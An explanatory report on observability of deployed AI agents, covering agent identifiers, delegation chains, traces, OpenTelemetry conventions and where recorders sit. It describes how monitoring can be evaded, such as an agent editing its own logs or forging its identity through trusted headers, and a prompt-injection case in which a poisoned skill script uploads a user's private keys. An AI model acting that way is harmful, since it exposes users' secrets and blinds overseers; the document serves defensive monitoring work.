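# Observability and Monitoring of Deployed AI Agents

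## What does it mean to observe a deployed AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions itself. Most current agents are built around a language model, and people use them to write software, answer customers, order stock and do office work. An agent is deployed once it is in use, whether by the public or only by the staff of the organisation that built it. Because an agent works largely out of sight, the people responsible for it depend on records to know what it has done, what it is doing now and whether anyone permitted its actions. Observability is how well those records let an outsider work out what the agent is doing and why.

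Suppose a clerk at a manufacturing firm asks an agent to reconcile October's supplier invoices and email the totals to the finance director. The agent's model can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model tools, runs the actions it requests and keeps the history of the job. The model outputs a request to list the files in the invoice folder, and the harness runs it and returns 212 file names. Each such request to outside software is a tool call. Further tool calls fetch October's payments from the bank and open the invoices. Forty of the invoices are scans, so the agent starts a second agent, called a subagent, to read them. The first agent then looks for a payment to match each invoice, adds up the amounts, drafts the email, asks for permission to send it, sends it, and tells the clerk that the October invoices are reconciled. The trace of the run is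 the ordered record of its model calls, tool calls, results and messages.

The clerk is the user. The deployer is the company that runs the agent and offers it to firms like this one, here an accounting-software company. The operator is whoever is responsible for the agent while it runs, here the manufacturer's finance-systems team. One organisation is often both deployer and operator, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "deployer" for both roles. Much later work on this subject starts from that paper.

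### How long agents run on their own

The invoice job might take a few minutes, but most stretches of agent work are shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasts about 45 seconds. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, nearly all the growth in turn length was in the longest turns, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

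People now run many agents at once, so the length of a single turn measures only part of the work to be observed. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by June 2026, OpenAI's internal users at the 99th percentile of usage regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work (*Research acceleration*, OpenAI, 2026). At Anthropic, interactive agent hours outnumbered employees' hours six to one by August. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. Most firms presumably use agents much less than AI companies do, but anyone with a handful of busy agents will also have too much output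 to read, and will end up reading summaries.

Running unattended is different from succeeding without help. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, OpenAI had found that more than half of the successes over the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. These hours measure how long a person would need for the task, and the agent may take much less time. An agent's run can also last much longer than the work it involves. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. The agent works only briefly between these long waits,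 during which the supplier may raise the price or stop answering.

### Observability, monitoring, visibility, explainability

Writers on agents use these four words loosely, so it helps to distinguish them. Observability is a property of a system and its records. People or programs monitor the system by examining those records, live or afterwards, to notice problems and respond. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on handing tasks to agents, counts verifying a task's outcome as monitoring, and separates direct from indirect monitoring. With direct monitoring, the agent might publish events such as "task started" or "checkpoint reached" for the person who delegated the task to examine. With indirect monitoring, that person infers progress from changes in a shared environment, such as a file system or a database. In the invoice case, the operator could wait for the agent to announce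 that the email has gone, or could check the outbox without relying on the agent's own account.

Visibility is a broader concept, which Chan and colleagues define as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. For example, a regulator who wants to know how many firms give agents access to their bank accounts can't find out from a single trace, even a complete one.

Explainability means being able to understand why a system produced a particular output. A trace might show the exact step at which an agent dropped an invoice but not why. The boundary with observability is blurry, since traces often include the model's written reasoning. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run and maintain agents, proposes also recording signals from inside the model, such as the scores it gives to possible next words. That is feasible mainly for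 organisations that run an open model on their own machines, as most operators have access to little beyond inputs and outputs.

Developers test agents before release, but Chan and colleagues argue that agents also need monitoring afterwards because users and deployers change them by connecting them to new tools, retraining them or wrapping them in a different harness. Two agents built on the same model can have different tools, and their instructions can make them behave differently. The US standards institute NIST also considers monitoring after deployment crucial, because AI systems vary in ways that are hard to predict.

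### Why ordinary software monitoring falls short

Engineers have monitored running software for decades. They collect metrics (numbers such as response times), logs (time-stamped records of events) and traces (the path of a request from one service to the next), and they look for errors, delays and departures from the usual path. This works well when programmers have set the path in advance.

Suppose the subagent in the invoice example can read only 31 of the 40 scans and returns 31 amounts. The main agent now has 203 invoices. It finds a payment for each one, adds them up and sends the email. Every service looks healthy, because the file store, the bank and the mail server all responded promptly with success codes, but the totals are missing nine invoices.

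Wang and colleagues describe two cases of this kind. In the first, a medical scheduling agent has instructions to keep a patient's existing appointment until it has confirmed a new one. It cancels the appointment first and then fails to find another slot. Each tool call can return a success code, because the fault lies in the order of the calls. In the second, a reimbursement agent reads a receipt, classifies the expense, checks it against policy and submits the claim without a technical error, but it has classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity. The trace contains every step from receipt to payment, but a conventional monitor that checks only the sequence of steps cannot detect that the classification is wrong.

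Agents are difficult to observe partly because they choose their actions at run time. There may be many acceptable ways to reconcile invoices, so whether an agent repeats yesterday's sequence of actions is weak evidence of whether it is working properly. The set of agents to monitor also changes. An agent may exist for only one task, and recent harnesses assemble subagents as needed from whatever tools and skills are available. An inventory made on Monday may not include the agent that is reading the scans on Tuesday. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that methods for determining when an agent had created a subagent were lacking. This matters partly because stopping an agent may require finding and stopping its subagents too.

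In conventional software, fixed rules generate the logs, and an engineer can usually trust them. But some of an agent's monitoring data comes from the same model that is being monitored, as Wang and colleagues point out, so an error in the model's reasoning can carry over into the data. The clearest example is the status report, in which the agent describes what it has done. An agent may report that "the October invoices are reconciled" when they are not, without any intent to deceive; the agent in the example had lost track of nine files. The end of a run therefore doesn't establish that the agent completed its task.

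### Four kinds of information, and who needs them

What should the record contain, then? Most of what people want to know about a running agent falls under four heads:

- **Identity:** which agent is acting, and for whom.
- **Task:** what someone has asked it to do, within what limits.
- **Progress:** how far the work has got, and what evidence supports that.
- **Approval state:** whether an action needs permission, and who or what granted it, for exactly what and until when.

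A green light beside an agent's name usually means that its program has sent a signal recently, but an operator may take it to mean that the work is going well. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), which describes a system for managing deployed agents, separates an agent's identity, its program's status, its tasks and approvals. A registered profile identifies the agent, the program that runs it and the machine it runs on. A "heartbeat", a regular signal from that program, shows only that the program has reported recently. Each task has its own number, under which the operator can follow its assignments, open questions and returned results. One of the system's workflows ties a request for approval to a particular revision of the plan and to digital fingerprints of the chosen input files. Under a rule like that, a finance director's permission to send one version of the October totals would not cover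 a version that the agent recalculated an hour later.

Different parties need different parts of this. In the invoice example they would ask roughly the following.

| Party | Question | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| User (the clerk) | Are the totals complete, and has the email gone out? | Progress |
| Operator (the finance-systems team) | Is the run stuck, and is it waiting for one of us to decide something? | Progress, approval state |
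| Deployer (the accounting-software company) | Is this agent keeping to the limits set for it, here and at our other customers? | Task, identity |
| Outside service (the bank) | Is an agent making this request, and did the account holder authorise it? | Identity, approval state |
| Regulator | How many firms let agents handle payment data, and who answers for a mistake? | Identity, task |
| Another agent (the director's mail assistant) | Which agent sent these figures, and was it entitled to send them? | Identity, approval state |

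The bank and the clerk need different information about the agent. The bank has no use for the clerk's progress bar, and the clerk could have a perfect record of the agent's identity and still not know that nine invoices are missing.

These parties also have access to different information. A deployer can generally see everything the agent outputs, while an outside service sees only the requests it receives. The company that supplies the model may see less than one would expect. When outside developers build agents on its models, Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests into one run. When it studied 998,481 tool calls from these customers, it had to analyze each one in isolation. It could not determine whether the financial trades among them were real or simulated, or whether a person later reviewed the agent's work. In Claude Code, its own product, it can follow a job from start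 to finish. Dividing the work among companies therefore limits what each can know, even if they all keep good records.

### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs

Chan and colleagues proposed three measures to close some of these gaps, and most later proposals elaborate on one of them. They aimed the measures mainly at deployers, who already handle an agent's inputs and outputs. They presented the measures as options whose drawbacks needed more study and did not call for immediate adoption.

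An agent identifier is a label or credential showing that an agent is acting and, in stronger forms, which one. On a request to the bank, it could be as simple as an extra line in the message header. The deployer can also attach what the paper calls an agent card, which lists the results of safety tests, the agent's permissions and goals, and the people and companies behind it. The bank might then refuse agents that fall below its security standard. A regulator that received complaints about an agent running a financial scam could trace the identifier on the transactions to the deployer and ask for an investigation or a shutdown.

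Real-time monitoring means examining an agent's activity as it happens and flagging or blocking what looks wrong. Software does most of this monitoring because of the speed and volume of activity. It suits breaches of clear rules, such as use of a forbidden tool, a leak of sensitive data or a payment above a set amount. The deployer can hold a flagged action until it confirms that the user approves. Some problems are visible only across many agents. For example, thousands of agents moving data quickly between systems could bring a server down, even though one doing so may be harmless. Real-time monitoring does not require storing the activity, which matters to business customers who will not let a supplier keep their data.

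Activity logs store some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later use. They help when nobody could have recognised a problem as it happened, or when investigators need to trace a harm back to a particular choice. Both deployers and outside services can keep logs. The deployer's log is better for working out how a tool affected the agent, while the service's log is better for working out what the agent did to the service. Some logs would have to be kept long after the agent stops running, because its effects may be slow to appear and the user may start a new agent from its memory. More detailed logs are more useful, but they also cost more and intrude more on privacy.

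An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of what live monitoring adds to a final check. They built 32 small office and computing tasks, ran each three times, and planted a wrong decision in 72 of the 96 runs, such as updating the wrong customer order. When the agent could repair its work after failing a final check, 99% of runs ended with the right result. But only half the runs were free of unsafe operations, the same share as with no intervention, because the repair came after the agent had already acted, for instance by altering the wrong order. When a monitor could interrupt the agent partway, 87.5% of runs were free of unsafe operations. The monitor caught every planted fault and raised no false alarms, but some harmful actions were already irreversible by its next checkpoint. Monitors are unlikely to detect faults as reliably in real deployments, where the faults are not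 planted.

Chan's summary of the paper, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, describes a large gap in the three measures. People can run agents on their own hardware or on rented machines, without a deployer. Some will not bother with monitoring, and those who intend harm will avoid it. Cloud companies could investigate unusually heavy computing use, and a bank could refuse any agent without a digital signature, though that requirement might also lock users into a few approved suppliers. The records can also expose a great deal about the people whose agents they describe, and somebody has to act on them. *Soei* (2026), a study of 45 real sessions with coding agents, found that about a quarter of the interactions that changed code ended without anyone or anything verifying the change.

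## Which agent is acting, and on whose authority?

Suppose a week after the October reconciliation, a supplier phones the manufacturer because its payment never arrived. The supplier's bank details in the accounts database are wrong, and nobody remembers editing them. The finance-systems team wants to know what made the change and who allowed it. Whether the team can find out depends on what label or credential the agent carried, and on whether the record of the change includes the permission behind it.

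### Designing an identifier

Chan and colleagues break the design of an agent identifier into three choices. One is which outputs should carry it. A header line works for a request to a bank, but an image needs a watermark, which a determined user can often remove. The designer might label only outputs that matter, such as purchases, or requests for computing power above a set amount. The invoice agent could reasonably identify itself when it queries the bank but not when it lists a folder.

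The designer must also decide who can see the identifier. For a payment, this could be the bank, the payee, the company that runs the bank's software interface, or some combination. Other agents may also need to see it, because some failures arise only when agents interact. But each additional viewer could use the identifier to track the agent's user.

Finally, identifiers vary in how specific they are. "An agent sent this" is enough for someone who only wants to know whether they are dealing with a person, and some laws require agents to disclose that much. The finance-systems team needs an identifier for the particular running copy of the agent, called an instance. Even a product name may not help them much, since a dozen copies of the same reconciliation agent might be running with different tools and instructions.

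Chan and colleagues also list in detail what the agent card attached to an identifier could hold:

- On the underlying system: test results for how independently it can act and how wide a range of tasks it can do, past incidents, results of tests for dangerous abilities, and the other models or components it depends on.
- On the instance: whether a user or another agent created it, its goal, its tools and permissions, how long it will run, the sector it works in, how many people it could affect and how badly, and how easily a person can oversee it.
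- On the people and companies involved: the user, the developers, the provider of the computing power, the providers of its tools, and any people it has dealt with.

The entry for the goal should cover both what the user asked for and what the agent appears to be pursuing. The second is hard to record, because somebody would have to watch the agent. Entries also go out of date at different rates. Test results for a model may stay valid for months, while an instance's permissions can change in the middle of a task. Chan and colleagues suggest asking for more detail where the activity is riskier, since a full card is intrusive and takes a lot of work to compile.

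### A label is not a credential

Anyone can write "I am the reconciliation agent" in a message header, so a bank that receives this label knows only that the sender wrote it. To confirm which agent sent the message, the bank needs proof that an impostor could not produce.

| What arrives with the request | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A self-declared label | The sender wrote this name | Whether the name is true |
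| An API key or bearer token (a secret that works for whoever presents it) | The sender has a copy of the secret | Who the sender is |
| A credential backed by a private key that the sender must use | The sender controls the key that an issuer assigned to this agent | Whether anyone authorised this action |
| A verifiable grant naming a person, an agent and a task | This person gave this agent this authority | Whether the action serves the person's purpose |

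Many agents authenticate with only an API key or a bearer token. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post based partly on public comments, warns that these secrets often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs, where another person or program can copy them. One remedy is a protocol called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which ties a token to a private key so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

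*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement built by their company, Aurite AI. The platform checks facts about a running program that the program cannot choose for itself, such as where it runs and which account it uses. It then issues a credential that expires within minutes, and the agent proves its identity through the encrypted connection. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that it is easy to let an agent, in effect, pick its own identity by mistake. This happens when a framework forwards the caller's name in a header and the program that enforces policy trusts that header.

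An agent can present a valid credential even after an attacker has replaced part of its software. A signed agent card can likewise contain incorrect test results, because the signature only shows who issued the card.

### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an existing login, often a service account, which is a login for software. If the reconciliation agent, its subagents and a nightly backup program all use the account "finance-service", the database will record the change to the supplier's bank details under that name, whichever of them made it. The team also can't disable the account to stop one of them without stopping the others.

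Lending the agent the clerk's own login is worse because, as Oswal and Cadeddu point out, every later log will show the agent's action exactly as if the clerk had done it. The clerk may take the blame for a change they never saw, or may blame the agent for one they made. These logs lack what security engineers call non-repudiation, which is evidence strong enough that whoever took an action cannot plausibly deny it. NIST singles out financial transactions and the sharing of health information as areas that depend on non-repudiation.

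When people run an agent on their own computer under their own account, as many programmers do, the agent can act as the user, with all of the user's permissions. NIST advises giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and linking these to the identity of whoever operates it.

### Tracing one change back to a person

In the same job with separate identities, the clerk authorises the reconciliation agent, which starts one subagent to read the scanned invoices and another to correct supplier records in the accounts database. Each grant of authority has its own number. When an agent passes authority on, the new grant also carries the number of its parent, the grant it came from.

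| Time | Grant | Parent | Acting for | Actor and instance | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | G1 | none | clerk | clerk | Authorises reconciliation agent R-17 |
| 10:06 | G2 | G1 | clerk | R-17 | Starts scan reader S-4 |
| 10:07 | G3 | G1 | clerk | R-17 | Starts records agent D-9 |
| 10:15 | G2 | G1 | clerk | S-4 | Reads scanned invoice 0388 |
| 10:21 | G3 | G1 | clerk | D-9 | Changes bank details of supplier 418 |

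The investigator starts from the last row, which shows that D-9 made the change under G3. G3's parent is G1, which the clerk granted to R-17 at 10:02. The investigator can then list everything that any agent did under G1 or any grant descended from it. That list includes the scan reader opening invoice 0388 six minutes before the change. If the invoice turns out to be a forgery with new bank details, the team has a good lead.

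For this to work, each call has to carry the grant number, the parent grant's number, the person, the agent and the agent's instance. The record must add the time, the tool, the action and the item affected. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proposes a similar format but makes the parent number, the instance and the affected item optional. In this case the team would need all three. Without the parent number, it would know that D-9 acted for the clerk but not that R-17 had started D-9. Without the instance, it could not tell D-9 from other copies of the same agent. Without the affected item, it would see that the database had changed but not which supplier the change affected.

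### How well can investigators reconstruct a chain?

Mishra and Sharad of Cisco argue that investigators cannot in general reconstruct this chain from ordinary logs, because the logs record events, their attributes and which event triggered which, but not the grant, or delegation, that each event happened under. If there were two delegations, the logs would look the same however the events were divided between them. Five events can be divided in 2⁵ − 2 = 30 ways that give each delegation at least one event.

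In one worked example, an agent reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a draft there and writes a report within a short time. Grouping these actions by time gives one job, by tool gives two, and by trace number gives five, and the logs don't contain the information needed to tell which is right.

The proof is sound but follows almost directly from its assumption that nobody recorded the permission. Without a record, no method can be guaranteed to recover the permission. An investigator might still guess well from timing and context, and Mishra and Sharad used simulated data to test how often such guesses fail.

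Their remedy is a gateway, software that sits between the agents and their tools. It creates the delegation number, ties it to an authenticated person and attaches it to every later call, including calls by subagents. It translates each tool's operations into a few common verbs such as read, write and share. When a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway marks it as unbound, so gaps in the record are visible. It doesn't read prompts or file contents. The gateway has to issue the numbers itself, because a compromised agent could otherwise attribute its actions to someone else's delegation.

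The simulation had 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, and ran three kinds of work 3,000 times each. Grouping events by trace recovered a median of only 6% of a delegation's events when the agent worked on several things in parallel, and 4% when it retried failed steps, because each delegation's work was scattered over many traces or fragments (a median of 35 in the parallel case and 55 with retries). Methods that also grouped events by time typically recovered all of a delegation's events, but this measure doesn't penalize including events from other delegations. According to the paper's results table, the median number of possible groupings these methods left ranged from 130 to more than 100,000. The paper's text and table attribute some scores to different methods, so the ranking of the methods is unreliable.

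Reconstruction with the gateway was perfect, a result that Mishra and Sharad acknowledge holds "by construction". The answer key came from the gateway's own records, and the score covers only calls that passed through it, about 80% of all calls in the simulation. The tests therefore measure how badly the alternatives perform.

The experiment is least informative about the harm of relying on ordinary traces for chains of subagents, the case closest to the clerk's. In the simulated work with subagents, each delegation happened to produce a single connected trace, and grouping by trace recovered all of the delegation's events at the median. Mishra and Sharad call this a coincidence of the setup, and it may be.

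The overhead looks low. In a small trial with real tool calls and about 70,000 events, the average record grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Typical investigative queries took one to three steps to write, compared with six to fourteen without delegation numbers. According to the paper, the overhead will probably be higher in large deployments.

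### What a delegation chain cannot show

A complete delegation chain shows whose authority an agent used, but not whether the agent used it as that person wanted. Mishra and Sharad give the example of a user who asks for a summary of fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet and searches the customer database, then reads a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large chat channel. All four actions fall under the same delegation. A monitor could detect that the agent had moved to more sensitive material without new approval and flag the run for review.

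The record does not show why the agent did so. It would look the same whether the agent misunderstood the request, a document contained hidden instructions (an attack known as prompt injection), or the user wanted the pay figures. It also does not establish whether the actions complied with company policy, which someone has to check separately. In the clerk's case, the chain shows that D-9 changed the bank details under authority that came from the clerk. It does not show whether D-9 relied on the forged invoice, or whether "reconcile the invoices" included permission to edit supplier records.

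A person can also try to hide misuse by splitting it across many small delegations. An insider might issue ten delegations that each let an agent read one sensitive document, and an eleventh that lets an agent send the results outside the firm. No single delegation looks alarming, but all of them are recorded under the insider's name, so an investigator who groups the records by person can see how they connect.

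### The state of the standards

Most of the components for verifiable identity exist, but no agreed standard combines them for agents. Forkast's *What Is Agent Identity* (2026) reported that nobody had ratified a single agent identity standard by mid-2026. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, told NIST in March that the identity layer agents rely on is "still maturing in its use and deployment".

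NIST's own effort began in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in which Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose to test how far existing standards can be applied to agents. They ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to link its actions back to a human's authorisation. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since finished its general guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse (NIST, 2026), and in October it published a post on design principles for agent identity systems, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The practical demonstration was still "planned" in November, according to the programme for Galluzzo's (2026) conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

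Much of this work builds on OAuth, the standard that lets someone give an application limited access to an account without handing over a password. The application receives a token and presents it with each request. Older tokens often grant broad rights, such as access to all supplier records. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows narrower rights, such as access to a single record. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, are meant to carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents, and to narrow the authority at each step. In the clerk's case, the scan reader could then receive permission only to read files.

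OAuth already handles one agent acting for one person. It has trouble with longer chains, where agent A starts agent B, which calls agent C. The identity company WorkOS advises firms that depend on such deep chains to "expect to pioneer". This gap matters because harnesses now routinely start subagents.

Agents on the open web pose a different problem, because the website has no prior relationship with them. *Agent Identity*, by shuji-bonji, classes Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, among identity schemes for the open web. Under the proposal, agents would sign their requests, and a website could check the signature against a public key to learn which key holder sent the request. The signature alone would not establish that a person approved the purchase or booking. NIST's project won't settle the matter soon, because it concentrates on agents inside organisations,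 and Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase.

### What about agents that nobody registers?

Identifiers work only for agents whose owners cooperate. Inside a company, anyone who can call a model's programming interface can create an agent. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that a control system covering only the agents reported to it governs "the compliant subset, which is not the interesting one". If an agent never requests a credential, the system that issues credentials has no record of it.

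They propose searching for agents by comparing the company's code, its list of running programs and the credentials it has issued. A program that holds a credential but appears in nobody's code deserves attention. They have written software for this search but not yet added it to their running system, and they don't report how many agents it finds. A company can also block any route to its tools that bypasses the gateway, so that even if an unregistered agent is running, it can't reach the accounts database.

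Agents are harder to trace outside the company, because people can run them without a deployer or combine services from several suppliers, none of which sees the whole agent. Chan and colleagues consider four responses to this problem.

Cloud companies that notice unusually heavy use could ask the customer to show that its agents carry identifiers or similar safeguards. This would miss agents that run on a laptop. It would also give a few large companies a view into much of what everyone else does with computers.

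Having banks and other services refuse unidentified agents seems the most promising of the four, because it doesn't require a census of agents and it applies where an agent could do damage. But an agent can avoid the official interface and use the website as a person would. NIST concedes that businesses serving consumers may struggle to tell agents from people, especially when the customer has given the agent a password. A bank could demand proof of a human identity for risky actions, though Chan and colleagues note that an agent might forge or steal the documents.

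Registration could also become easy enough that honest users don't avoid it. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites and helped make encrypted connections common. A similar body could certify agents that people run themselves, which would reduce the risk of locking users into a few approved suppliers. Courts and regulators could encourage the use of identifiers by considering it when they decide who is liable for harm.

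None of these measures would stop a determined criminal, because a scammer's agent that needs only an email account may never encounter a service strict enough to refuse it. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting the requirement to businesses and to high-stakes services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens. That may be enough in the case of the supplier's missing payment, because the manufacturer owns the accounts database and can refuse any change that arrives without a valid grant.

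## How are an agent's actions recorded?

The delegation chain in the supplier's case showed that one subagent, S-4, opened invoice 0388 at 10:15 and another, D-9, changed the bank details at 10:21. To find out whether the invoice led to the change, the finance-systems team needs a record of what D-9 read and did in those six minutes. Whether the team has that record depends on what the recording software captures, where it runs and how much of its output is kept.

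### Logs, metrics and traces

A log entry such as "10:21:08, supplier 418 updated" records one event on its own. Metrics such as tool calls per minute take little storage and are easy to set alarms on, but nobody can trace "failed calls: 0.3%" back to a particular supplier.

A trace also records how events are connected. Each timed step is a span, with a start, an end and a status. Every span except the first has a parent, the step that led to it. *A^2E* (2026) describes an auditing tool for agents in which the top span represents the whole run and the spans below it represent increasingly specific activities. Operators can calculate metrics from traces afterwards, as Google Cloud does for the number of model calls, but they can't reconstruct a trace from metrics.

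Here is a shortened trace of the October job. It leaves out most of the model calls and all but one of the scans.

```
Start     Duration  Step                                 Status  Result
10:02:10  29m 05s   invoke_agent reconciliation (R-17)   ok
10:02:14       1s   ├─ execute_tool list_files           ok      212 names
10:02:20       3s   ├─ execute_tool get_payments         ok
10:02:30   3m 20s   ├─ execute_tool read_invoices        ok      172 amounts
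10:06:00  12m 40s   ├─ invoke_agent scan reader (S-4)    ok      31 amounts
10:15:12      15s   │  └─ execute_tool read_scan         ok      invoice 0388
10:07:00  14m 30s   ├─ invoke_agent records agent (D-9)  ok
10:20:55      13s   │  ├─ chat (model call)              ok
10:21:08       2s   │  └─ execute_tool update_supplier   ok      supplier 418
10:22:00      40s   ├─ chat (model call)                 ok      draft email
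10:31:02       1s   ├─ execute_tool send_email           ok      sent
10:31:05      10s   └─ chat (model call)                 ok      final report
```

Every status is "ok", although nine invoices are missing and a supplier's bank details are wrong. The useful evidence is in the contents. The team can open D-9's model call at 10:20:55 and read the text the model received. If the forged invoice is in it, D-9 had the new bank details seconds before it made the change. That would be a much stronger lead than two events six minutes apart, though it wouldn't prove that the invoice caused the change.

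The trace also has a gap of more than eight minutes before the email went out, because the agent was waiting for permission and nobody had set up a span to record the wait.

The step that changed the supplier's record might carry these fields:

| Field | Value in this step |
|---|---|
| Trace number | The same for every step of the run |
| Span number and parent | This step's own number, and that of D-9's span |
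| Name | execute_tool update_supplier |
| Start, duration, status | 10:21:08, 2 seconds, ok |
| Tool name and call number | update_supplier, and a number matching the model's request |
| Arguments | Supplier 418 and the new bank details |
| Result | One record changed |

Some tools keep less of the arguments. The tracing tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), for example, can store a short preview and a digital fingerprint of them. Investigators can use the fingerprint to verify a copy of the original request if they find one, but not to recover the request itself.

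A trace stays complete only if each program passes the trace ID to the next, usually in a message header that follows the Trace Context web standard. The five agents in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) each write a separate log, so following a request between agents requires joining the logs first. Even a complete trace may omit the cause of a failure. According to *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), standard spans don't record how fresh an agent's stored memories are, so an outdated memory read at step 3 may go unnoticed until step 18 fails.

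### The OpenTelemetry conventions

The step names in the trace above come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its conventions for generative AI are a shared vocabulary, so that one tool can read traces from many agents. They name the following operations, among others:

- **Running agents:** create_agent, invoke_agent, invoke_workflow and plan.
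- **Calling models:** chat, generate_content and embeddings (turning text into numbers for search).
- **Using tools and data:** execute_tool and retrieval, with further conventions for memory and for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools.

Attributes are the labelled values on a span. Those for generative AI have names that begin with "gen_ai" and cover the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that answered, the reason the model stopped, and the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists no attribute for an approval or for the grant behind an action. A team that wants its traces to include the grant numbers from the delegation chain has to add its own field.

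An agent's span can comply with OpenTelemetry's conventions and still record very little. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, in the version from before the conventions moved to a new location, requires only the operation and the model's provider in every case. It requires the agent's name when available and its identifier "if applicable".

Recording prompts, tool arguments and results is optional because they can contain sensitive data. VS Code Copilot, the coding assistant used as the example in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, doesn't record them by default. With that default, the trace of the invoice job would lose most of its right-hand column. It would show that D-9 had called update_supplier, but not for which supplier.

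The whole vocabulary is still unstable. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved it out of the main conventions into a separate repository. According to Datadog (2026), this lets the group in charge make changes without waiting for the main release cycle. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) found no official release there as of 21 August. In November, *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) still gave the overall status as "Development", OpenTelemetry's label for work that may change.

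Changes so far have affected basic fields. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider and ended the recording of each chat message as a separate event. Greptime (2026) says those events had filled long conversations with entries that were hard to search. Existing recording software is supposed to keep sending the old names until someone switches it over. A dashboard that looks only for a new name will miss data from a program that still uses the old one, and may show zero without reporting an error. The programme of Observability Summit North America (2026) described adoption as uneven. For now, an operator should record which version of the conventions each agent uses and test that the fields the operator needs arrive.

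### Where the recorder sits

| Position | What it captures | What it misses | Could the agent alter the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's code | Whatever steps the programmers marked, including planning and memory | Unmarked steps, and the work of other programs | Yes, if it can edit the code or the log |
| In the harness | Model calls and tool calls, with inputs and results | What a command does once it is running | Yes, if its account can write to the log |
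| At a gateway between agent and tools | Requests and responses that pass through | Calls by other routes, and work on local files | Not easily, but it may find a way round |
| In the operating system | Programs started, files opened and hosts contacted | The agent's reasons, and changes inside remote services | Only if it gains administrator rights |
| At the outside service | The requests received and the changes the service made | Everything the agent did elsewhere | Only if it can break into the service or has rights over its logs |

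Recorders inside the agent's code are the easiest to fit to a particular job. With the toolkit in *Traccia* (2026), a programmer adds one line above a function to record its inputs and outputs. By default, the toolkit also limits span nesting to ten levels so that a runaway loop can't exhaust the computer's memory. Other limits affect long jobs. LangSmith, a commercial tracing service, caps a trace at 25,000 steps, according to *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026).

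The harness is a better default place to record actions, because every tool call has to go through it. It copies each command it runs into the log, so the model can't misdescribe the command there as it could in a status report. This protection doesn't extend to the model's written reasoning, which only the model writes. A harness on a programmer's laptop may keep its log in a folder the agent can write to, and an agent with command-line access could then edit or delete the log. Immediately sending each entry to another machine removes most of that risk.

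A gateway runs under a separate account and can cover many agents, but it works only if the network forces their traffic through it. The outside service has the best evidence of what changed. In the supplier's case, the accounts database could show the old and new bank details even if every log on the agent's side were lost.

No single recording point captures everything, so it makes sense to use at least two that don't share an account. For the invoice agent, records from the harness and the accounts database would be enough to answer most questions. An agent that runs arbitrary commands on a computer also needs a recorder in the operating system.

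### Commands and their effects

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what the harness log leaves out. An attacker adds an instruction to a skill, a folder of guidance and scripts that an agent can load for a type of task. The instruction is to refresh a cache by running sync_cache.sh. This script uploads the user's private keys, which give access to other computers, and then runs the checks the task requires. The harness log contains one successful command. The operating system's record shows a program opening the key file and then connecting to an unfamiliar host.

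AgentSpy makes that second kind of record. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and records the system calls made by the agent and every program it starts. System calls are requests to the operating system to start a program, open a file or connect to a host. Another tool logs network traffic so that the numerical addresses in the record can be matched to host names. AgentSpy leaves out very frequent calls that add no new file, program or host, such as repeated reads of an open file. An investigator can therefore establish from the record that a program opened a key and contacted a host, but has to infer that the key was sent.

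The software then counts the commands, files and hosts in each run. In one task, an agent had to find fabricated entries in a bibliography. One step in its log was a few lines of code that made 35 connections to Crossref, a database of publications, to look up seven titles.

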